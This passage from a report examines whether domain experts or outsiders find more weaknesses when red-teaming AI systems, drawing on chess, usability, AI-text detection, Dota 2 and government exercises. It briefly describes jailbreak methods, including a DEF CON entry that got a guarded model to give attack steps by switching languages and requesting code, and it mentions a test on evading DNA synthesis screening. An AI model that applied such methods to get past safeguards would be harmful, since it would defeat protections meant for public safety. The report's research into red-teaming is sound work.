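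This is the most direct support for the view that experts see what others miss, though the company gives no counts. Expertise also helped people ask good questions. Anthropic's science fellows, taking part for the first time, found they had to draw on their subject knowledge to get useful information out of the model.

Another exercise tried to measure how much specialist knowledge still adds. Five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. Each pair had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered version of the fungus that causes rice blast. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists.

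The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the independent experts who graded the plans could not reliably tell which kind of team had written them. The best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic concludes that the generalists had largely overcome their lack of expertise. The specialists' small advantage came from noticing technical details, such as the fact that several resistance genes acting on connected pathways would involve a trade-off, which the model had not mentioned.

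With only five teams, a slight difference in scores means very little. Every team also had somebody who knew the models well, so the exercise can't show how biologists would have done alone. The trade-off between the genes is better evidence. Nobody had told the specialists to look for it, and a team that didn't know about it would have had no reason to think anything was missing.

A later, larger exercise tested Mythos 5.2 with 16 participants in each of two scenarios, one of which was about viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's results, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), specialists in those viruses submitted the highest-rated report, but no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic says the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing research that was only superficially relevant and treating small variations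 on existing work as more original than they were. A person has to know the existing work to notice either of these failures.

Mowshowitz agrees that the model falls short of replacing world-leading specialists, but doubts that this way of testing will give advance warning of a model that can replace them. The doubt seems reasonable, because experts' descriptions of the mistakes that hold one model back don't show how soon the next model will stop making them.

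Automated tests can also misjudge answers. In one of Anthropic's tests, models are asked to design DNA fragments that would get past the checks used by companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic says the automatic scoring can pass designs that would not produce a working virus and reject approaches that might be valid, and it plans to drop the test.

### Clinicians and chatbots

In medicine, the danger usually comes from a wrong answer that a patient or doctor believes. For *Red Teaming ChatGPT in Medicine to Yield Real-World Insights on Model Behavior*, Chang and colleagues (2025) brought together 80 clinicians, medical and engineering students, and technical professionals to test OpenAI's models with realistic clinical cases. Six reviewers with medical training then reread the answers. About 20% of the 1,504 responses to 376 prompts were inappropriate because they were unsafe, inaccurate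 or biased, or failed to protect privacy.

The mixed teams searched for inappropriate answers and medically trained people judged the responses, a sensible division of work. The study doesn't establish that clinicians wrote better prompts than engineers, but it does suggest that medical review has to be repeated for each model. GPT-4o, which came out after the event, gave inappropriate answers about as often as the earlier models, and about 21% of the prompts that GPT-3.5 had answered appropriately got inappropriate answers from newer versions.

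### False legal advice at DEF CON

A researcher at CSET won the prize for best single submission at DEF CON in 2024 and described the experience in a post for the centre. The target was OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI, with a second model acting as its guardrail. The researcher began with a jailbreak. Asking how to carry out an attack with Botox failed, but the request worked when it switched between languages and asked for the steps as a computer program. The report earned the researcher a first bounty.

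On the second day, the organisers added a harder category for flaws that were substantial and statistically demonstrated. They also required submissions in English, because the judges had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean, which they could not read.

At first, the researcher didn't see how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. After talking to an organiser, the researcher realised that the target was the model card's description of the model, which did not mention legal advice. The researcher remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for legal research, and knew that language models readily invent facts, which could do real damage in legal advice.

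The researcher first looked up common misunderstandings of the law and tried to get the model to agree with them. It often did, but the researcher had to read each response closely to be sure it was wrong. The researcher then asked about laws that did not exist. In one prompt, a supposed lawyer with a case about food trucks asked for a summary of Nevada's AI Sanitation Bill. The model wrote one and included a bill number. Any summary had to be false because there was no such bill.

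Eight prompts of this kind worked with high probability. The judges asked for 20, so the researcher wrote 12 more and won. The organisers then changed the model card to say that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was not a substitute for a qualified professional. The researcher thought the submission won because it showed that the model was unsuitable for a whole class of uses, not just that it sometimes misbehaved.

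The researcher attributed the win to understanding what counted as a flaw, knowing generally what language models can do, and having a sense of which failures hurt people. Although none of these is legal training, one of the researcher's main conclusions was that AI safety testing will need subject-matter experts. A company that wants its model to give legal advice will need a panel of lawyers to design the tests and evaluate the answers. A company that wants to show its model won't give legal advice will probably need one too.

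The prize winner had to look up the law, but the invented bill worked because it removed the need for legal judgement. That trick can't show how the model handles real laws, which are what most people would ask about. Testing that would mean returning to the first approach and reading every answer closely, which a lawyer would do faster and with fewer mistakes overlooked.

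## Does expertise narrow where people look?

The winning submission at DEF CON asked about a law that did not exist. A lawyer might never have tried this, because clients ask lawyers about real laws. The usual psychological explanation for experts' failures is that they know so well what a sensible question or a good move looks like that they rarely try anything else. Another explanation is that someone who has watched a program do something very hard may assume it can also do easy things, and not check.

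Psychologists and economists have measured both tendencies, though seldom in people who were trying to break a machine.

### A familiar solution can hide a better one

The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, occurs when a familiar solution stops people from seeing a better one. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) describes the classic demonstration, which the psychologist Luchins published in 1942. He gave people five puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which could be solved by the same method. That method also solved the next two puzzles, but more than 80% of people missed a shorter one that worked too. The following puzzle could be solved only by the shorter method, and 64% of people failed to solve it. In a group that had not done the first five puzzles, 5% failed.

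To study real experts, Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a well-known trick that young players learn early, in which a player sacrifices the queen to leave the enemy king trapped by its own pieces. Here it took five moves. The other mate was less familiar but took only three. The researchers asked for the shortest win and set no time limit. Players who missed the three-move mate then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that only that mate worked. Another 24 weaker players saw only this second version.

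| Level | Average rating | Players | Found the short mate when smothered mate was possible | Found it when smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 2554 | 6 | 100% | – |
| International master | 2443 | 6 | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 2305 | 11 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate master | 2129 | 11 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 1895 | 8 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1677 | 8 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 1506 | 8 | – | 0% |

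When the familiar smothered mate was available, masters did about as well as class B players did without it. Bilalić and colleagues estimated that the familiar solution lowered masters' performance by roughly 600 rating points. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent is expected to score about 3%.

Every player saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter one. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically seven to ten seconds, so laziness doesn't explain the failures. Other experts also underestimated the effect. Twelve strong players who were shown both solutions guessed on average that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate, and one said the researchers would have to find a harder problem.

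The players who were stuck didn't know it. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes a follow-up that tracked the eye movements of candidate masters. The players said they were looking for a shorter mate, but they looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The effect persisted even after the smothered mate was removed from the position. Players who had first seen the position with both mates took 78 seconds to solve the version with only the shorter one, while a similar group that had not seen it took 37. A company therefore can't learn much by asking its testers whether they have considered everything.

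### Why this is weak evidence against experts

Weaker players did no better. Bilalić and colleagues also tested some players below candidate master on the position with both mates, and none of them found the short one. A company would have gained nothing by replacing its masters with club players, and would have done best to hire grandmasters.

The pattern held in two more experiments. In one, 36 players looked for the best move in four positions that each had a good familiar move and a better unfamiliar one. International masters and grandmasters found the better move 92% of the time, masters 69% and candidate masters 35%. All of them solved a fifth, easier problem. The other experiment tested 12 specialists in one opening. They first saw a position in which one detail ruled out the standard plan, then one that kept that detail but changed others so the plan worked again. Four of the five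 grandmasters found the plan, and none of the seven other players did.

The grandmasters' perfect score in the first experiment probably overstates their ability a little. Only six took part, and the researchers' statistical model estimates an average grandmaster's chance of finding the short mate at 64%. But the effect was in the same direction in all three experiments.

Some older studies seemed to catch experts doing worse than beginners. Bilalić and colleagues review three of them:

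- Bridge experts had more trouble than novices in adapting when researchers changed the deeper rules of the game, although they still played better than the novices.
- Waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. A better-controlled repeat of the study found the opposite.
- People who knew a lot about baseball did worse on a word-association test when the words suggested a misleading baseball answer.

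Bilalić and colleagues object that these studies took the experts out of their field, since bridge with new rules is a new game and knowing about baseball doesn't make anyone an expert in word association. This is a fair defence of experts at their ordinary work, but breaking a machine isn't their ordinary work either. Someone who tries to beat a Go program through its blind spot is playing something close to Go with different rules, in which some moves that would normally be terrible are good. The bridge study may therefore be a better guide than the chess experiments to how experts would do as testers.

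Bilalić and colleagues think the grandmasters did so well because stronger players had met the less familiar pattern more often, so it came to mind within the few seconds they spent looking. Grandmasters remember good chess, which includes the short mate but not moves that work only because a particular program misjudges them. Professionals who used KataGo for years would likewise have had few memories of large loops to draw on, however strong they were. If this explanation is right, testers get past the obvious approach by knowing how machines fail.

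The effect also seems to occur only when the familiar idea works. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tracked the eyes of experts and novices in positions where the familiar move was either a blunder or good but not the best. Players who chose the good familiar move kept looking at it throughout. All the experts and most of the novices avoided the blunder, and their attention gradually moved elsewhere.

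This may make jailbreaking easier to learn than some other kinds of testing. If a jailbreaker's favourite trick fails, the model refuses and the jailbreaker has a reason to try something else. The danger of searching too narrowly is greater when the trick still works. The crowdworkers who kept reusing a template in Ganguli and colleagues' exercise had no reason to look further. Something similar seems to happen in medicine. Bilalić and colleagues cite research in which experts reading chest X-rays tend to miss further abnormalities once they have found one.

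### Expecting a clever machine to manage easy questions

A person who can answer college physics questions can nearly always do primary-school arithmetic. If people reason about machines in the same way, they will look for weaknesses among the hardest problems and skip the easy ones. They would miss, for example, KataGo's failure to make a fairly simple move that would have saved its loop of stones.

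Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured this kind of reasoning in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They recruited paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 sets that researchers use to test models, on subjects from law to logic puzzles. The survey collected 18,972 pairs of estimates.

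For most random pairs of questions, people didn't change their minds. Learning what a model knew about a television sitcom, for example, didn't change what they thought of its arithmetic. The researchers therefore trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change people's minds, and used it to choose more of those pairs as the survey went on.

People changed their expectations of a model more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. BERT's predictions, which followed the survey data here, put the chance of a change at 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour barely raised expectations about a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer lowered them. An easy question is therefore quite informative, but only if the model gets it wrong, which people don't expect.

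Vafa and colleagues then asked how well these expectations matched what eight real models could do. If y is 1 when the model answers correctly and 0 when it doesn't, and b is a person's estimate of the chance that it will, the score for one question is

y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first term rewards confidence in correct answers, and the second rewards doubt about wrong ones. The constant α sets how much the wrong answers count. A user with α = 1 would rely on the model whenever b is at least 50%, and a user with α = 99 only when b is at least 99%. The researchers averaged the scores over many questions and rescaled them to run from 0 to 1.

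GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at the 50% threshold (0.569) but the worst at the 99% threshold (0.379). Alpaca, a small and much weaker model, scored best at the 99% threshold, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that people become overconfident about the largest models, so a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose to give it.

The gap between 0.379 and 0.392 is very small, though. When α is that large, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model gets wrong, and at these two scores, people gave either model a slightly more than 60% chance of answering those questions correctly. The more robust finding is that people were bad at predicting where any of the models would fail. The estimates at this stage also came from BERT's imitation of the survey respondents, not from the respondents.

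Some of the failures closely resemble those that experts are thought to miss. Llama-2, an open model from Meta, correctly calculated an economic quantity but got a sum with a few small numbers wrong. It kept track of one set of football players as they swapped positions but failed on a puzzle with almost the same wording. In both cases, seeing the correct answer had made survey respondents more confident that the model would get the other question right.

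Llama-2 is far weaker than current models, and a tester who tried those questions today would probably find no weaknesses. But newer models' abilities are still uneven. In the 2025 physics olympiad, for example, GPT-5 misread a graph after getting the theory right.

The respondents were ordinary members of the public, so the study can't establish whether experts are more easily misled. Experts might be, because a mathematician's clear sense of which problems are harder is based on what people find hard, and the mathematician may trust it too much when judging a model. But a mathematician can also tell when a model has solved a hard problem by a method that doesn't carry over to an easier one. Vafa and colleagues suggest that people's expectations may change as they learn what the models can do, which would make experience with models more useful than expertise in the subject.

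### Novices, specialists and double specialists

To find out which kind of skill matters, a study has to compare people who have one kind with people who have the other, or both. *Finding Usability Problems Through Heuristic Evaluation* (Nielsen, 1992) came fairly close. It examined a bank's telephone service, which customers operated by pressing keys. Evaluators read a printed record of a customer trying to move $1,000 between two accounts, and listed the design problems they found. The worst problem was that the system let customers enter all the details before announcing that they had no access to the function.

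The evaluators were 31 computer science students with no training in usability, 19 usability specialists, and 14 "double specialists" who also knew telephone systems of this type. The final list had 16 problems.

| | Novices | Usability specialists | Double specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major problems found, on average | 29% | 46% | 61% |
| Minor problems found, on average | 15% | 36% | 59% |
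| All problems found, on average | 22% | 41% | 60% |
| Evaluators needed to find about three-quarters between them | 14 | 3 | 2 or fewer |

Usability specialists are trained to find faults, so in this report's terms they are closer to professional testers than to domain experts, who would have been bank staff. Knowing the type of machine still helped them a lot. Most of the difference came from a few problems specific to telephones. For example, a telephone menu should name each option before giving its number, so that callers don't have to remember a number before they know whether they want it. Of the double specialists, 71% noticed that this menu gave the number first, compared with 11% of the other specialists and 3% of the novices.

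The novices showed no sign of finding problems that specialists missed, which they should have done if training narrowed people's attention. The ordinary specialists did better than the novices on 15 of the 16 problems. The two groups tied on the other, a menu that skipped from option 1 to option 3, which 42% of each group noticed. The double specialists did better than the novices on all 16.

The list favours the novices slightly less than it might seem to, because Nielsen compiled it from everything the evaluators reported. He designed the study and presumably knew the dialogue best, but six of the 16 problems had not been on his own original list.

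But a careful reader could recognise these faults from the page. Nobody had to do anything strange to trigger them, so a habit of trying only sensible inputs was unlikely to get in the way. The results show how much knowledge of the machine helps people who are already skilled at finding faults. Nielsen had no group that knew telephone systems but not usability, so the results don't show how much that knowledge helps on its own.

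### Recognising text that a machine wrote

Experiments on recognising AI-written text more clearly separate skill in the task, such as a linguist's or editor's knowledge of writing, from familiarity with the machine, which people gain by using ChatGPT every day. The task is closer to an overseer's job than to a tester's, because readers judge whatever text they are given.

Most people can't tell AI-written text from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) summarises research in which 4,600 participants in six experiments judged whether short self-descriptions were written by AI. They were right 50–52% of the time, and guessing would have given 50%. In another study, training raised accuracy only to about 55%.

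Experts in the subject of a text are not much better at telling whether AI wrote it. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026) reviews studies of this, including one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI-written academic texts and 64% of human ones. In smaller studies, experienced reviewers of research on shoulder and elbow surgery had trouble telling whether AI wrote abstracts in their own field, and professional coaches had the same trouble with a half-marathon training plan.

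The most quoted result comes from *Can linguists distinguish between ChatGPT/AI and human writing?* (Casal and Kessler, 2023), which tested 72 reviewers for leading applied linguistics journals. Each read four abstracts from a pool of eight, half of them by GPT-4. They identified 38.9% correctly, and nobody got all four right.

That is probably no worse than guessing, because Casal and Kessler counted "not sure" answers as mistakes. If the reviewers had said "not sure" 22% of the time and tossed a coin for the rest, they would have scored 39%.

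More damaging evidence comes from interviews afterwards, in which seven reviewers explained their decisions. Most of their rules usually misled them. They took smooth, coherent writing as a sign of a human author and awkward connections as a sign of a machine, and were right in two of the nine cases where they relied on this. They were right in two of seven cases when they relied on specific detail, and in one of five when they relied on a personal voice. That makes five out of 21, when guessing would give about ten. Reviewers often gave several reasons for one decision, so the cases overlap and are weaker evidence than 21 separate judgements would be. Still, the linguists seem to have known what good writing looks like and assumed that a machine couldn't produce it.

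Frequent users of language models did far better. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) collected 150 magazine and news articles by people and had a model write another article with the same title for each. Five frequent users, with no training or feedback, judged whether a person or a model had written each of the 300 articles. Their majority vote was wrong about one, even though the researchers had paraphrased some of the model's articles to disguise their origin and had told the model to write others in a more human way.

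By contrast, four people who rarely or never used language models for writing did little better than guessing. On the first 60 articles, they caught 57% of the AI-written ones and mistook about 52% of the human-written ones for AI. Yet they rated their confidence at 4.03 on a five-point scale, compared with 4.39 for the frequent users. They thought fancy words were a sign of AI writing, when the real clue was a small set of words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They also expected people to make fewer grammatical mistakes than machines, when people made more.

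It would be easy to conclude that using ChatGPT a lot is enough. The way Russell and colleagues found their readers suggests otherwise. Of the first five people they hired, only one did well, and that person edited AI-written text every day. They then recruited ten more frequent users with a background in editing or writing. Five passed a short test of difficult articles, and four of those went on to get at least 90% of the full set of 60 right. Sorted by background, the 15 people look like this:

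| | Seldom or never used language models | Used them often |
|---|---|---|
| Worked with text | 0 of 3 succeeded | 5 of 11 succeeded |
| Other work | Nobody tested | 0 of 1 succeeded |

The three who failed despite working with text were a writer, a transcriber and editor, and an English tutor who also wrote copy. The one frequent user who didn't work with text was in finance and used three models daily, but not for writing. The sample is tiny, and some recruits who failed the short test might have passed the long one. The results are therefore only weak evidence that neither working with text nor using models often is enough, and that most people who do both still fail. The famous result of one error in 300 comes from five people whom the researchers chose because they were good at the task.

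Readers skilled at detecting AI writing also had blind spots. One of the five knew the words ChatGPT overuses but had never used Claude. In the batch with articles by Claude, this reader caught only 80% of them and mistook 30% of the human-written articles for AI. Inexperience with Claude doesn't fully explain these errors, because three other readers who had never used it caught nearly all of its articles. The first reader had also relied too heavily on one clue. Another reader, who relied on signs of informality, caught at least 87% of the AI-written articles in each of the first three batches, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none when o1-pro was instructed to sound human.

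This looks a lot like the Einstellung effect in people who know the machine. When a rule has always worked, they don't notice that they need a better one. The majority vote was almost perfect because the five readers used different rules and seldom failed on the same article. That is a good reason to choose testers who work in different ways.

Language models have since learned the task as well. Some of the same researchers report in Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, that models given only a written request have become much better at telling whether a human or an AI wrote a text's prose, with accuracy rising from 55% for GPT-4o in 2024 to 94% for Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon mistook only one of 9,687 human texts for AI writing. Russell and colleagues paid each reader $2 per article, so a vote of five cost $10,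 while GPT-6.1 Sol now costs about three cents per document. Nobody has compared the five readers with these models on the same texts, but hiring the readers for routine checks would be hard to justify.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A study shows that expertise does harm only if experts do worse than people who know less at the same task. Only the baseball study clearly found this, and its word-association test is very different from testing an AI system. The linguists' mistaken rules may be another case, but Casal and Kessler didn't give the same abstracts to people without training in linguistics, and Russell and colleagues' non-users had mistaken rules too. The chess experiments found that seeing a good solution can keep almost anyone from finding a better one, but that the best players are affected least. The other studies show only that being skilled at a task isn't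 enough to find out how a machine fails at it.

Researchers could test this directly by building two kinds of weakness into a language model that answers, for example, questions about drug doses. Some weaknesses would appear in response to questions that a competent pharmacist might ask, while others would need an input that no pharmacist would bother with, such as a misspelled name or a question about a drug that doesn't exist. Half of the testers would be pharmacists and half would have no medical training. Randomly chosen members of each group would spend a day learning how language models fail. An automatic check would decide whether an attack had worked, so that nobody's success depended on being able to judge the answer.

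If expertise narrows the search, pharmacists should find fewer of the odd weaknesses than people with no pharmacy training who have had the same lesson about models. If expertise just isn't enough on its own, both groups should find about the same number, and the lesson should help both. The lesson might also help little, as David Levy's knowledge of chess programs seems to have helped him little over his three matches.

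The researchers should record every input, not just the successful ones. Bilalić and colleagues learned most from where their players looked, and the nearest equivalent here is the range of questions a tester tries. If pharmacists tried a narrower range but found just as many weaknesses, they would have searched efficiently, as experts are supposed to.

The experiment would need more people than most of these studies had. If 40% of untrained testers and 20% of pharmacists found an odd weakness, researchers would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Four groups would require about 320 people, roughly the number who attacked Anthropic's classifiers in one week.

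## Have experts and outsiders been compared fairly?

Outsiders may have found so many weaknesses mainly because there are so many outsiders. Some also have more to gain from breaking a machine than experts do, and most of their failures probably go unreported. If these factors explain their record, stories about weaker players beating strong engines are very weak evidence about skill.

### How repeated attempts add up

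Suppose each attempt to break a system succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't affect the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding at least once is about 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 99% after 500. In a month-long contest run with the UK's AI Security Institute, Gray Swan (2025) counted 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts to make AI agents misbehave, a rate of about 3.4%. At that rate, someone who tries 20 times has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

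Publicity distorts the comparison further. Suppose 1,000 outsiders each have a 0.5% chance of finding a weakness and 10 experts each have a 20% chance. On average, five outsiders and two experts will succeed. Anyone who hears only about the successes will credit outsiders with five of the seven successes, although each expert was 40 times as likely to succeed as each outsider. Miroslav Kvicala mentioned the 30 or so losses that came before his draw with the chess engine Komodo, but most people presumably wouldn't.

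The outsiders' greater numbers make the comparison unfair as a measure of skill, but they are a real advantage to a company that wants to find weaknesses. If the company can hire the 1,000 outsiders for the price of the 10 experts, it should.

The number of people sharing the attempts also matters, because ability varies so much. HackerOne's *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF* reports that roughly a third of the participants in one contest solved every challenge, while many solved very few. Suppose five people make 20 attempts each. If everyone has a 1% chance per attempt, at least one attempt succeeds 63% of the time. Now suppose one person in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the rest have none. The average is still 1%, but five people picked at random succeed only 37% of the time, because they often include nobody with any ability. A hundred people drawn from the same population, making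 one attempt each, would succeed 63% of the time. So a crowd has an advantage over a small team even when both make the same number of attempts, unless its members all copy the same trick.

### OpenAI Five: two games against 7,257

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI spent ten months training a program called OpenAI Five by having it play the game against itself. On 13 April 2019 the program beat OG, the world champions, 2–0.

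Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) point out in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a single match like this doesn't prove the program can cope with everything people might try. OpenAI already knew that clever strategies could beat its earlier one-on-one program, so it let anyone play OpenAI Five online from 18 to 21 April, in an event called Arena. The public won 42 of 7,257 games, or 0.58%, and 29 of the 3,193 teams won at least once.

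The public beat a program that the champions, OG, had failed to beat, but OG played it only twice. If OG had a 30% chance of winning each game, more than 50 times the public's average, it would still have lost both games 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Over nine games, it would have had a 96% chance of winning at least one. Even a team with a 75% chance per game loses two in a row about 6% of the time. The match was good evidence that OpenAI Five was very strong, but almost no evidence about whether champions were worse than the public at finding its flaws.

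The public's win rate is uncertain too. People often quit when they were losing, sometimes as soon as the two sides had picked their characters, and OpenAI counted those games as wins for its program. With those games included, people won 42 of 7,257, or 0.6%. Without the 3,140 abandoned games, they won 42 of 4,117, or 1.0%. People would probably have lost most of the abandoned games, so a fair figure lies between 0.6% and 1.0%.

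The teams were also very uneven. One team took 10 of the 42 human wins, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). Luck can't explain that record, because a team winning at the average rate would need about 1,700 games to win ten, and Arena was open for 78 hours, enough for about 100 games of normal length.

The winners also included professionals. ONE Esports identifies the first team to win as Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand. The day after OG's defeat, the AI researcher Alex Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick the program couldn't handle, and that every professional team would try to beat it because consistent wins would bring free publicity (Irpan, 2019). A team that failed could keep quiet. "The public" in Arena therefore included some of the best players in the world, and its 42 wins can't all be credited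 to outsiders.

Human teams first won after 459 games, according to GamesBeat. If their chance of winning each game had equaled the final average, the probability of waiting that long would have been about 7%, or under 1% if the 459 games exclude abandoned ones. Perhaps players learned from each other, or better teams joined later. WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* reports that OpenAI had switched off the program's learning, so anything that worked once could work again.

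It's less clear what the winning teams did differently. An earlier version of the program put too much effort into large group fights early in a game. Opponents who avoided those fights got ahead, and the program then lost slowly, often after more than 45 minutes. By the time of Arena, it had learned to avoid fights and gather resources when it was behind. Alpha Red's win took 45 minutes, while OG had lost both its games in under 40, but Alpha Red also made 34 kills to the program's 24, so the team wasn't avoiding fights.

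Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that players had worked together to compile a list of the program's weaknesses but found no exploit that was easy to carry out, according to PCGamesInsider.biz's *Over 99 per cent of players couldn’t beat OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot*. If so, Dota differed from Go, where a strong amateur could learn one attack and win with it almost every time. The champions, OG, also tried to exploit the program's weaknesses, according to WIN.gg, but they had only two games in which to do it.

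### Experts and the public in Singapore

Singapore's exercise comes closer to a direct comparison. IMDA, the government agency that regulates media and technology there, worked with the American nonprofit Humane Intelligence to look for stereotypes in four language models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology tested the models in person in November 2024, and members of the public tested them online in December. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives the results:

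| | Experts, in person | Public, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Countries | 9 | 7 |
| Time available | Half a day | Any time over 12 days |
| Answers flagged as biased | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flagged answers that annotators accepted | 1,335 (60.4%) | 1,887 (60.8%) |

The acceptance rates are practically identical, but they mostly measure how well participants predicted what the annotators would accept, which has more to do with judging failures than finding them. Participants flagged an answer only if they thought it was biased, so the rates leave out every prompt that got a harmless reply. Someone who found one stereotype in 500 attempts could score 100%, the same as someone who found one in two.

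So the public judged as well as the experts did. This is mild evidence against the view that judging needs specialists, but the subject was unusually easy for non-specialists. Someone who grew up in Seoul can recognise a stereotype about people from another part of South Korea without training in sociology. The same result would be much more surprising in virology.

The experts had more accepted answers per person than the online public, but they may not have worked faster. IMDA credits them with about 30 each, compared with an online average of six. The figure of 30 fits 45 testers, assuming the 54 participants included one annotator from each country. The experts had two sessions of two hours, according to the University of Tokyo (2024), which sent some of the Japanese participants, and they had trained the day before. They averaged about seven accepted answers an hour. The online participants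 matched that rate if they spent an average of 50 minutes on the task.

Even the matching acceptance rates could be a coincidence, because the rate depended heavily on language. Annotators accepted 49% of the answers that experts flagged in English and 67% of those in regional languages. A group that did more of its testing in Thai or Korean would get a higher overall rate without being any better. IMDA concludes that the models' safeguards may be weaker in regional languages, which seems plausible. But IMDA staff marked the English answers and an annotator appointed for each country marked the rest, so some of the annotators may have been more lenient.

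IMDA's rules probably suppressed whatever advantage outsiders have. IMDA wanted to know what happens in everyday use, so it told the experts to imitate normal conversations and avoid hacking. It also gave three points for a success that took one prompt and one point for a success that took three prompts. These choices suited IMDA's purpose, but they ruled out many of the methods jailbreakers are known for.

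The experts also helped design the exercise, which the table doesn't show. In workshops beforehand, they listed examples of local stereotypes and chose the categories to test. They suggested caste for India and bias against young people for Vietnam. The public then looked for weaknesses in categories that the experts had already chosen.

Local knowledge could also help testers search for weaknesses. The Thai team gave one model a false, insulting explanation of an idiom that describes someone with cleverness or expertise gained through experience, and the model repeated the insult. A tester who didn't know the idiom couldn't have devised that test, though most Thai speakers presumably could have.

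A second edition, described in IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), had more than 80 participants and tested whether apps leak data. It can't be used to check the first edition's results.

### Attackers and ordinary users in the NIST pilot

In autumn 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran a pilot evaluation called ARIA, which included a red-teaming exercise open to any adult living in the United States. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that 457 people signed up. The organisers specifically invited AI researchers, lawyers and security professionals, so the crowd included experts.

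ARIA compared testers who had different instructions, not experts with amateurs. Red teamers had to make an application break its rules, for example by getting a television guide to reveal the end of a series. Field testers used the applications as a customer would, to plan a meal or a trip. NIST also gave each application a fixed list of prompts.

NIST (2025) publishes example scores for three applications. These are the scores for breaking the rules, on a scale where 10 is the worst:

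| Application | Fixed prompts | Red teamers | Field testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 3.00 | 3.87 | 3.42 |
| Television guide | 5.00 | 5.40 | 3.26 |
| Meal planner | 5.33 | 4.24 | 2.50 |

The applications had different tasks, so the rows can't be compared with each other. In every row, people trying to break the application got worse behaviour out of it than people just using it. These are only examples from a pilot, and the gap is small for the travel planner, but it is substantial for the other two applications.

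In these terms, the professionals who used KataGo were field testers and the researchers who beat it were red teamers, so the difference in their results mostly reflects their different instructions.

The fixed prompts did surprisingly well. There were only eight for the meal planner, all about a Fourth of July barbecue. One mentioned a nut allergy, and another asked for the hamburgers and hot dogs to be as raw as possible. Whoever wrote them had thought about how a meal can go wrong, and that seems to have helped more than a live tester's freedom to improvise.

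Grading affected the results about as much as instructions did. In their first round of marking, NIST's annotators found that an application had broken its rules in 29% of their definite verdicts. In the verdicts NIST lists as calibrated, the share was 18%. A study that used different graders for experts and the public could easily produce a gap of that size by accident.

### What usually differs between the groups

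Most of the evidence about experts and outsiders comes from cases in which the two groups were not doing the same thing:

- OG had two games to find a way of beating OpenAI Five, while the public had four days and could keep trying.
- Professional Go players earned nothing by breaking KataGo. In Anthropic's public challenge, a universal jailbreak was worth $20,000.
- The specialists who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic mostly used a version without safeguards, so there was little for them to jailbreak. Contest entrants had to get past the safeguards before they could learn anything about the model's knowledge.
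- IMDA's experts had to behave like normal users. A hobbyist at home can type whatever nonsense comes to mind, with no colleagues watching.
- A contest counts as a success for outsiders if anyone wins, whereas people tend to judge an expert on that expert's own results.

Some of these differences favour experts. Access to a model without safeguards makes an expert's work much easier, and an expert paid by the hour can spend a day on an idea that fails. But the differences don't cancel out, and nobody can correct for them afterwards without a record of who tried what and for how long.

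Selecting people after seeing their scores also complicates the comparison. For a later exercise at a security conference, Humane Intelligence chose its testers from the 30 highest scorers in the ARIA pilot. That is a reasonable way to find good testers, but in any group of 457, some people will score highest even if everyone is equally able. Only a second test can separate skill from luck, and its results have to include the people who do badly the second time.

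### How to run a fair trial

A fair trial would recruit three groups: domain experts, people with machine-specific skill, and members of the public. The organisers would register everyone before testing starts and include them all in the results, even those who give up after an hour. Everyone would get the same number of hours, the same version of each system and the same software. DEF CON's 2024 exercise met some of these conditions. According to CSET, all participants tested one model through Inspect, an open-source tool from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

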